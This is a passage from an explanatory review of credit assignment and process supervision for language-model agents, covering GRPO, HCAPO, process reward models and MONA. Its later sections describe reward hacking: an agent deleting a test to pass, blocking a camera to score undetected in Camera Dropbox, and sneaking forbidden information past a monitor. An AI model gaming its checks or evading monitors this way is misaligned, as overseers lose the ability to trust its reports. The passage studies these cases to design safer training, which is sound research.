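They also warn against fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration. In the worst case, the agent keeps returning to situations that can't reveal the model's mistakes, so collecting more data never corrects them. This is a reason to keep updating the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes, as Christiano and colleagues did.

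Sometimes the records can't settle the matter. Zhang proves this with a small example that also works for the billing agent. Suppose half of the fields that look unused really are unused, and the agent can recognise these from something the log doesn't record. It drops exactly those fields, and every migration succeeds. These records fit a world where dropping a field that is in use causes failures and keeping an unused one is harmless, but they fit equally well a world where dropping a field that is in use is harmless and keeping an unused one causes failures. An agent that always drops fields that look unused would fail half the time in the first world and never in the second. A few deliberate experiments could tell the two worlds apart, but more records of the same kind could not.

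### Methods for dividing the result

Jia and colleagues suggest that if step-by-step feedback works better in practice than feedback on final results, the cause is probably the training algorithms rather than a lack of information in the results. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026 that aim to make feedback on final results work as well. Several of them adapt two ideas from 2019.

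Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced one of them, RUDDER, which trains a model to predict the final result from the run so far. Each step's credit is the change in that prediction. The Freeciv agents got similar rewards from their judge, although that judge learned from games that the researchers had replayed. A poor predictor would keep predicting success until the refunds failed, so whatever happened just before would get the blame.

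The other idea is hindsight credit assignment, by Harutyunyan and colleagues. It compares how likely an action is among runs that turned out a certain way with how likely it is overall:

ratio = P(action | situation, success) / P(action | situation).

In the example of 100 migrations, the agent dropped the field in 40% of all runs but in only 12 of the 60 successful ones, or 20%. The ratio of 20% to 40% is 0.5. Multiplying it by the overall success rate of 60% gives 30%, the success rate of the runs that dropped the field. For the runs that kept the field, the ratio is 80% to 60%, or 1.33, which gives a success rate of 80%.

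This arithmetic is easy when each action is a choice between two options. But an agent that writes its own commands may never produce the same command twice, so developers can't just count how often each one appears among the successes.

### Comparing runs in a group

Many developers of language models don't try to separate the steps. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets

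score = (its result − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every step in an attempt receives that attempt's score, even if the step was a mistake.

Over many runs, this still pushes the agent in the right direction. If we treat the 100 migrations as one group and don't divide by the standard deviation, each success scores 0.4 and each failure −0.6. Dropping the field then gets an average score of 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.3, and keeping it gets +0.2. But individual runs are unreliable, since 12 of the 40 that dropped the field succeeded and so pushed the agent to drop it again. Harmless steps are also rewarded or penalised for results they didn't affect.

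If every attempt in the group gets the same result, all the scores are zero. This would happen if a developer scored the billing migrations by their tests on the day they finished, because every migration passed.

Zhang thinks a score shared across all steps can work for shorter chains of reasoning but is increasingly uninformative for agents. In one test on software tasks, agents' runs averaged about 64 rounds of action and response.

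### Hindsight for language-model agents

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, combine group comparison with the hindsight idea. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, and each attempt gets the usual group score.
2. The researchers show the same language model a situation from the run together with the successful outcome, and calculate how likely it now finds the action that the agent took.
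3. They divide this likelihood by its average over all the steps in the run. Steps above the average get a ratio greater than 1, and a cap prevents extreme values.
4. They multiply the final reward by this ratio, standardise the result across the group, and add it to the group score with a chosen weight.

The model only has to score text it has already written, which is much quicker than writing new text. Scoring took about 8% of training time.

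Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a simulated home, and on WebShop, where it looks for a product that matches a description. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a model with 7 billion parameters completed.

| Method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One score for the whole run | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| PPO | A second network predicts the result from each situation | 80.4 | 68.7 |
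| GiGPO | Groups runs by the situations they share | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | Group score plus hindsight | 91.4 | 73.8 |

Separating the steps helped considerably in these tests. HCAPO beat GRPO by 13.8 percentage points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop, and the gains were similar with a smaller model. But HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is well within the variation between training runs, and each method had only three runs. Tan and colleagues also took the other methods' results from earlier papers rather than rerunning them.

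These tasks are much easier to learn from than the billing migration. In WebShop, agents trained with GRPO took about 8 steps on average, and those trained with HCAPO took about 6. At η = 0.85, more than a quarter of the signal from the first step would remain after 8 steps, compared with about 0.02% after 52. Success or failure is also known as soon as each task ends, so the tests don't show whether the method can handle delayed results.

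HCAPO's ratio also differs from the one in the original theory, which compares an action's likelihood with and without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead compares an action's likelihood with that of other actions in the same run. A routine action the agent would have taken anyway can therefore earn extra credit without contributing to the success. Zhang treats such scores as proxies until researchers have checked them against reruns or other evidence of what the action caused.

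The method also relies on the language model's prior knowledge. If nothing in the log or the reported outcome suggests that the quarterly refunds need the dropped field, the model has no basis for assigning that action a low probability. Even if the model did assign it a low probability, HCAPO cancels negative hindsight scores in successful runs to avoid discouraging useful behaviour. HCAPO would therefore still reinforce step 8 with the full group score if the billing migration counted as a success on the day it finished.

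## Does judging each step work better than judging the result?

HCAPO and similar methods start from the final result and work backwards to the steps. Developers can instead collect feedback on each step directly, which is called process supervision. They then usually train a process reward model to score steps in the raters' place. If each step of the billing migration is scored separately, nobody has to work out afterwards how much each one contributed to a failure. But whoever scores step 8 still has to know what dropping the field will do three months later.

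### From a rater's mark to a training signal

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They showed raters a school maths problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. They counted all steps before it as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After removing unreliable raters and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

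Their process reward model is a language model that reads a solution up to some step and gives a probability p that everything so far is correct. Training minimises −log p where the label is "correct" and −log(1 − p) where it is "incorrect". For a step that raters marked as wrong, the penalty is 2.3 if the model gives 0.9 and 0.22 if it gives 0.2.

Developers can use these scores to choose among finished answers. Uesato and colleagues had a model write 96 solutions to each problem, added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, and took the answer with the highest total. If three solutions reach 12 with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, their total of 0.8 loses to a single solution that reaches 18 with a score of 0.9. The scores can also guide training. At each step, the model writes 96 possible next steps and continues from the one with the highest score. The developers then train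 the model on the solutions built this way.

For comparison, the team trained an outcome reward model, which also scores every step but learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right. They also compared a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, a form of process supervision, with one trained only on whether its final answers were right.

| How the model learned | How it chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
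|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps barely changed how often the final answer was right, but it greatly reduced the number of right answers with faulty reasoning. In one such solution, a model trained on final answers wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total.

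The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the process reward model, apparently because it had learned to check steps even though it wasn't trained to. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it learned this because a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

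Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that process supervision clearly improved final answers too. The team used MATH, a set of competition problems, and collected 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues did. When a process reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model. The team needed fewer labels for the same performance when it asked people to label wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly.

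The harder problems probably explain part of the disagreement. *ProcessBench* (2024) consists of 3,400 maths solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, the school problems that Uesato and colleagues used. The share was 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems. A developer who rewards right answers will therefore rarely reward a wrong step on the school problems, but will do so more than half the time on the olympiad-level ones. The two teams also used different models and amounts of feedback, so comparing their results can't show how much the difficulty mattered. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to select finished solutions, and didn't test whether training on the scores would help as much.

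### Correct steps and useful steps

Uesato and colleagues told raters to count a step as a major mistake if it was wrong or if the right solution was no longer reachable "without undoing that step". The first test is whether the step is correct, and the second is whether the work can still succeed with that step in place. The two tests usually give the same result in school maths but often differ in the billing migration.

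Step 8 does what the agent intended, the database accepts the command, and every test still passes, so a rater who checks for correctness would approve it. Now suppose the agent had spent five steps copying the database and running last quarter's refunds on the copy. Those steps would have revealed the missing field, but a rater looking for progress might call them a waste because they move no data and make the run longer.

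To score usefulness, developers need an estimate of what happens next. *AgentPRM* (2025), which proposes a process reward model for agents, calls this a step's promise and defines it as

Q(s, a) = average final result of runs that continue from situation s after action a.

The value of a situation, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions the agent might take in it. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than the agent's average action. *AgentPRM* combines promise with a measure of progress, which accounts for how successive steps depend on each other.

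Unlike the correctness of a command, the promise of a step depends on what the agent does afterwards. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time without the trial refunds and 95% of the time with them, the trial raises its success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial adds nothing for an agent that ignores the result.

Labelling instructions differ in how they handle the conflict. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models beyond maths, counts a sensible step as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, and gives a correct but redundant step a middle grade. It also marks a step as bad if checking it would take a lot of effort. That last rule might have caught step 8, because nobody could confirm from the log that the field was unused, but it would also penalise many good steps that are hard to check.

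Neither kind of label solves the problem of delay. A correct step may still do harm later, and judging how promising a step is before the outcome is known is a form of foresight feedback. Process supervision helps most with entanglement, and it helps only where people or models can tell a good step from a bad one.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

Developers also have to turn step scores into a judgement of the whole run, for example to choose between two migrations. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being correct. Adding up the scores gives 99 out of 100, but the chance that all 100 steps are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

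The table compares three invented migrations, with each score giving the chance that a step is correct if all the earlier ones are.

| Run | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 steps at 0.99 | 59.4 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| The same, plus 20 needless steps at 0.99 | 79.2 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 59 steps at 0.999 and one at 0.30 | 59.2 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

An agent can raise the sum of its step scores by adding needless steps, and one very doubtful step hardly lowers the sum or the average. The product of the scores is the chance that every step is correct, which is what matters in a proof. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores solutions this way. It also notes that if every step has the same error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At an error rate of 1%, half the runs contain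 a mistake by step 69.

Multiplying the scores is wrong if each one already gives the chance that every step so far is correct, as the scores of Uesato and colleagues do. If step 8 lowers the score to 0.7 and the 52 steps after it are flawless, the score stays at 0.7 to the end, which is the chance that the whole run is correct. Multiplying the last 53 scores would give almost zero.

The minimum depends only on the worst step, so it avoids this double counting, but it doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful. Ten steps at 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9, although the chance that all ten are correct is 35%.

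Products and minimums both assume that one mistake ruins the run. This is usually true of a proof, but an agent that mistypes a command can read the error message and try again. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) list sums, averages, weighted sums and extremes as ways to combine an agent's scores. They found that the choice can make a real difference, and picked the best method for each task.

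### Finding the weakest link

The choice also matters when developers want to learn step scores from final results. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, criticise methods that fit the sum or average of step scores to the final result, because every step then gets equal credit. They start instead from the rule that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong.

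Their model estimates, for each point in a solution, the probability p that the work so far contains an error. Under the rule, the probability for the whole solution should be the highest of these. But when the researchers trained on the plain maximum, the model learned to give useful scores only at the last step. The last step comes after all the others, so a model can predict the result from there without locating the error. They therefore replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

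predicted error = Σ w_t × p_t, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ e^(p_j/α).

Points with a higher probability of error get more weight, but every point gets some. The result is close to the maximum when α is small and close to the plain average when α is large. Suppose the four points of a short solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.53 and the maximum is 0.9, while the formula gives 0.66 with α = 1 and 0.88 with α = 0.2.

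ProcessBench measures how often a judge correctly locates the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a sound one. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so a judge that accepts 90% of sound solutions but locates the first error in only 30% of faulty ones scores 45. The weakest-link method scored 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while the best rival methods trained on the same models scored 30.9 and 38.1.

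The improvement on the larger model is small, and the researchers chose α using the MATH portion of ProcessBench itself. They tested only maths and acknowledge that their method still performs worse than models trained on human step labels. The rule the method relies on also fails when wrong steps lead to a right answer, and it fails for the billing migration, which counted as a success when it finished.

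### Replacing the human labels

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers use repeated runs instead. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if some of those attempts reach the right answer. The label therefore reflects whether the model can reach the right answer from that step, not whether the step itself is correct. If a step contains an error but three of eight continuations correct it, the step may get a good label. A sound step in a very hard problem may get a bad label because all eight continuations fail later.

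Another option is to ask a general-purpose language model to check the steps instead of training a model to do it. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, reports that in ProcessBench's tests, existing process reward models generally failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and often did worse than a general-purpose model with suitable instructions.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, give more recent scores. The table below adds the weakest-link result.

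| Source of step labels | Judge | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Repeated runs | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Final results, weakest link | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Repeated runs and a stronger model | Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| None, instructions only | GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
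| None, instructions only | o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The first three judges have similar base models, but the one trained on human labels was trained on a different collection of solutions from the other two, so it differs in more than its labels. The judge trained on repeated runs nearly matches the one trained on human labels on school problems but does far worse on olympiad problems. A capable general model outperforms all three without any step labels. Human labels were better than the substitutes, but developers may no longer need to collect them for maths of this kind.

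### When training on results produces step-checking

Uesato and colleagues noticed in 2022 that an outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues turned this side effect into a training method called TIPS. Their judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or not, and then judges whether the final answer is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if it is right about the final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it marked the steps.

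Training on only 3,200 solutions still improved the marks, raising a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct and just below o1-mini. The model needed to write out its reasoning. In a test on a related model, the score rose by 13.9 points with written reasoning and by 0.7 without it. Reasoning that finds the faulty step tends to lead to the right verdict, so training reinforces it.

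The researchers also derive a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the result before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the result that remains once every step's correctness is known.

Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike at first glance, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A judge that gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of that uncertainty. In maths, knowing which steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the last term might be 0.1, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If the last term is 0.6, as it might be for an agent's task, the lower bound is negative and so guarantees nothing.

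The experiments fit this reasoning. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first bad step in an agent's run, the same 4-billion-parameter model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan, Cong and colleagues explain that an agent often fails because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, and no single step is clearly wrong. The billing agent's failure to test the quarterly refunds is one such omission. In maths, training made one weaker model better at giving verdicts but worse at marking steps, apparently because it had found a shortcut to the verdict.

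This is a strong argument for judging results when they are reliable. Results can also take less text to label. In Uesato and colleagues' study, the label for a final answer was one to four tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, while written solutions took hundreds. Feedback on results also doesn't require people to understand the method. Engineers can measure a computer chip's power consumption and area and train a system to improve them, but they would need detailed expert knowledge to judge each layout decision, and they might mark down a good one because they didn't understand it.

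Uesato and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits other tasks. They also argue that approval of individual actions gives a system less incentive to manipulate its users, if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes.

### Judging an agent's steps

An agent's steps are harder to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so this has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that when a model looks things up as it reasons, a judge has to check both the logic of each step and whether the retrieved text supports it. It is also often impossible to run an agent again from a given step because, as Oh and colleagues point out, nobody can unsend an email or restore a deleted file.

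Even so, early results with tools were encouraging. In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,731 steps in tasks that required several tools, such as web search and a calculator, and rewrote the faulty ones. The best language model picked the corrected step over the faulty one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Process reward models also beat outcome reward models at selecting the best run, by 19% for runs from an untuned model and 11% for those from a tuned one. The labels used to train these reward models came from a language model rather than people.

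More recent methods try to do without step labels altogether. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, ask an existing commercial model whether each step made progress towards completing the task. It returns a probability for each step, which they convert to

step credit = (probability − average for comparable steps) / standard deviation,

and add, with a chosen weight, to the usual group score. The credit separates useful from useless steps even when every attempt fails and the group score is therefore zero. At the start of training, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on the household tasks of ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop.

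With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, adding the credit to GRPO raised the success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Adding it to GiGPO, which already gives separate credit to steps, raised success by only 4.9 percentage points on ALFWorld and 3.5 on WebShop. The log given to the judge also shows whether the run succeeded, so this is hindsight feedback, available only after the outcome is known.

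The choice of which steps to compare matters a great deal. An untrained WebShop agent often buys the wrong product, so buying gets low scores and searching gets high ones. Suppose purchases average 0.2, all steps average 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Compared with all steps, a fairly good purchase that scores 0.4 gets a credit of −0.4, so the agent learns to browse more and buy less, although it can't succeed without buying. Fan, Zheng and colleagues spotted this before training and compared purchases only with other purchases, which would give the same step +0.8. The billing agent could similarly learn to test less if its early attempts at testing were clumsy and the judge scored them low.

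*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses written criteria instead. A language model drafts the criteria for each type of task before training, and they cover whether a step reveals useful evidence, carries out something the task requires or is invalid. In a sample of early runs, 96.5% failed, but human annotators and a language model found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed runs. Part of the reward counts each criterion only the first time the agent meets it, so repeating a useful step adds less reward.

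Oh and colleagues take step scores from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. They compare how likely it is to take an action with how likely an earlier version was:

step score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

where β is a constant. An action that training made twice as likely scores 0.69β. In theory, this equals the action's advantage, Q − V, under the reward used in training, and it needs no new labels. But it also preserves that reward's mistakes. If earlier ratings had reinforced dropping fields that look unused, step 8 would get a high score.

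Training on any learned judge risks reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the process reward model without reasoning any better. Hand-written rules can be exploited too. When Fan, Zheng and colleagues replaced their judge with one, agents learned to satisfy it with actions that did nothing for the task. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* recommends checks that a program can carry out exactly, such as whether a step's output has the declared type. These are harder to fool, but a database without the refund field could pass them all.

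### What is left for people

People no longer need to mark every step, but somebody has to decide what a good step is. For a database migration, one criterion might be that the agent runs every scheduled program, including the quarterly ones, on a copy of the database before it deletes a field. A language model can draft a list of criteria, but a person who knows the client's business is more likely to think of the quarterly refunds. With that criterion on the list, a judge can penalise step 8 on the day it happens.

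People can also audit a sample of the judge's decisions. If they check 300 randomly chosen steps that the judge approved and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But at a rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-step runs would still contain a mistake that the judge had approved. It therefore makes sense to check more of the steps that are hard to undo, such as deletions.

Experts can help most in fields where models are weaker judges. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects flawed solutions in medicine, science, coding and other subjects, in which experts have marked the errors. On some of these tasks, experts did better than the best models of early 2025. Recchia and colleagues leave open whether a judge trained on the steps of maths problems can find errors in fields such as medicine or law, where reasoning is less orderly and errors are more ambiguous.

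Auditors will disagree with each other, too. Uesato and colleagues' figure of 3.5% for right answers with a wrong step is an average over raters. It falls to 0.5% if two raters must both see a mistake and rises to 6.5% if one is enough, even though they were checking school maths and had a reference solution. Raters who disagree about step 8 may both read the command correctly and differ only on whether anyone still uses the field, which they could settle by asking the client's accounts department.

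## Should an AI be trained on real consequences or only on advance approval?

Hindsight simulation, delayed reward models and many process reward models are designed to bring feedback closer to what eventually happens. Some safety researchers think developers of very capable AI systems should instead keep real outcomes out of training. They argue that training on outcomes reinforces any plan that produces a good-looking result, including plans that no overseer understands.

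In the version of the billing migration with three faulty steps, the agent uses step 41 to delete a test that would have caught the wrong refunds. If developers reward runs in which all the remaining tests pass, the deletion helps the agent earn that reward. Training then makes such deletions more common, even if nobody noticed this one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. The agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that reward but insufficient alone. Deleting the test earns nothing by itself, and without the deletion the faulty refund program would have failed the test. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward directly, as when a chatbot flatters a user.

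Farquhar and colleagues worry more about the multi-step kind. A longer plan gives an agent more ways to interfere with its own evaluation, and it can lead to situations that people have never seen and can't judge.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative. Such an agent picks the action that it expects its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length, whereas a goal-directed agent picks the action that it expects to lead to the best results. Christiano later restated this in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* as maximising V(*a*), how good the operator would consider action *a* "upon reflection".

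Ought, a non-profit research lab, argued in its 2022 essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" that developers should build AI systems from reasoning steps that people can follow and check, instead of training them end to end on results.

David Lindner, one of the researchers behind *MONA*, told Filan in a 2025 interview that some people had used the term "process supervision" for exactly what his team was proposing. The term now usually means rewarding each step and training the system to maximise the total reward. His team chose a new name partly to mark the difference.

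### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training is short-sighted, and the overseer supplies the foresight:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. It receives an immediate reward for what it has achieved, which is often zero in the middle of a task.
3. An overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually follows, and this estimate becomes a second reward.
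4. Training makes the action more or less likely according to the sum of these two rewards. Nothing that happens later counts towards it.

In the table, s_i is the situation at step i, a_i is the action, and T is the last step. r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval. As before, γ sets the weight given to later rewards.

| Training | What action a_i should maximise |
|---|---|
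| Ordinary | r(s_i, a_i) + expected value of Σ γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j), for j from i + 1 to T |
| MONA | r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i) |

Developers can do this with existing software by cutting each recorded run into one-step episodes, adding the approval to the reward, and training as usual.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper shows that an agent choosing an action under ordinary training could gain from controlling every later situation and reward, whereas under MONA it could gain only from controlling the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof is short because later rewards don't appear in the formula for MONA. But the theorem also confirms that a MONA agent has a reason to make the overseer think too well of its action.

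MONA doesn't train on the final result, so it doesn't have to work out how much each step contributed to it. That avoids the problem of entanglement, but the overseer still has to foresee delayed effects.

Developers also have to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible, provided that the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm within it and overseers can still judge it well. For a research agent, that might mean assessing its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. He says ordinary chatbot training is already close to MONA because developers usually train on ratings of single replies.

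### Why rewards for each step aren't enough

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on an agent, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't mention whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The agent could therefore do well by writing a test in which an empty list should give zero, and then a program that always returns zero.

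The following invented scores show why a separate reward for the tests may not prevent this.

| | Score for tests | Score for program | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The overseer prefers the thorough tests, but training on the sum of the two scores favours the easy ones because they make the program's reward easier to earn. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the overseer's scores for the tests, 0.5 for the easy ones and 0.8 for the thorough ones, so it favours the thorough tests. In the real experiment, the score for the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, so ordinary training favoured easy tests even more strongly.

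The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites research that identifies this kind of summing as a main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. That research proposes valuing an action by the lowest reward that follows instead of the sum. In the table, the minimum also favours the thorough tests. But if the easy tests had scored 0.7, their minimum would have been 0.7 and training on the minimum would have favoured them, while MONA would still have favoured the thorough tests.

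Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same feedback on each step and trained each kind ten times. Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

The set-up was artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems. The researchers therefore told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, so that training could improve its performance.

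Filan also asked why MONA had discouraged easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. His team didn't try a scorer that judged correctness alone. With such a scorer, MONA would neither encourage nor discourage easy tests, so the result would depend on the agent's initial habits. MONA therefore works best when the overseer rates the first step of a hack at least slightly lower than honest work.

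### The blocked camera

Another experiment, Camera Dropbox, allows longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and should push one into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, then push in the first.

The agent's measured reward is 1 for each box it pushes in. Its true reward, which it never sees, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. Each move subtracts 0.01 from both rewards. Before these deductions, blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes raises the measured reward from 1 to 2 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.

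Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original team's released data to calculate how often each kind of agent hacked. The last two columns of the table follow from those rates, again leaving out the penalty for moving.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
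| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who saw only the measured reward would choose the agent in the first row. But ordinary training doesn't always find the hack. Farquhar and colleagues describe a set of three runs in which one never found it, and so earned a much lower measured reward.

To test whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering how much reward hacking earns, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always hacked. The agent learned to stop hacking, which supports their claim that MONA changes the incentive itself.

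But the approval in these runs was ideal. The researchers worked out the best strategy under the true rewards, then used that strategy's expected future reward as the overseer's forecast. When they added random errors to the forecasts, short-sighted agents did the task less reliably. Training that looked several steps ahead made up for poor forecasts, but looking further ahead also made hacking more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more moves, training could safely look further ahead, but in real work developers won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

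### When approval depends on outcomes

The overseer's forecast protects against multi-step hacking only if it doesn't depend on the agent's actual results. In a loan-application experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results a frozen model reached when it finished the task, and the agent again learned to sneak forbidden information past a monitor.

In the test-writing task, this can happen if the overseer scores a set of tests by having a fixed model write a program for them and counting how many the program passes. Easy tests then get high approval because the program passes more of them. The agent still has an incentive to write easy tests, but now for the fixed model instead of its own future self.

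Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of producing approval, from roughly the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts whether it will help if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation, and the result determines the approval.
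5. The AI finishes it in a simulation.
6. The AI finishes the real task, which amounts to ordinary training.

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases. The last three have a lot in common with methods that did well in earlier tests. Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation relies on simulated results, and repeated runs from a given step rely on what the AI does next. Tan and colleagues go further by working out the credit for each step from runs that have already succeeded. In *MONA*, a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explicitly rule out step rewards that developers derive from outcomes.

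A delayed reward model is harder to classify. If it learned only from old migrations, its predictions don't depend on what follows the agent's latest action. But if developers keep adding the agent's own results to its records, the model will begin to give high predictions to tricks that produced good-looking results.

### Can a model learn to give approval?

In practice, a model would have to learn to give approval in the overseer's place, much as a reward model stands in for raters. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. One simple model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second.

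The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its average true reward was −0.36, not much better than the −0.5 an agent gets for wandering for all 50 moves. The absence of hacking proves little, because an agent that can hardly push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer hack.

Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have started to hack. Heath's results therefore don't show whether approval from a learned model can be both safe and useful.

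### Move 37

MONA gives up some good strategies along with the bad ones. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players, who later came to admire it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move hard or impossible to learn, because an overseer wouldn't have foreseen its value.

Supporters of advance approval reply that AlphaGo's move 37 was safe to reinforce because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward may be wrong, a strange plan that scores well could be a discovery or an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which. If a migration agent reports a perfect result by a method nobody understands, its client can't tell whether the agent found a better method or exploited a flaw in the reward.

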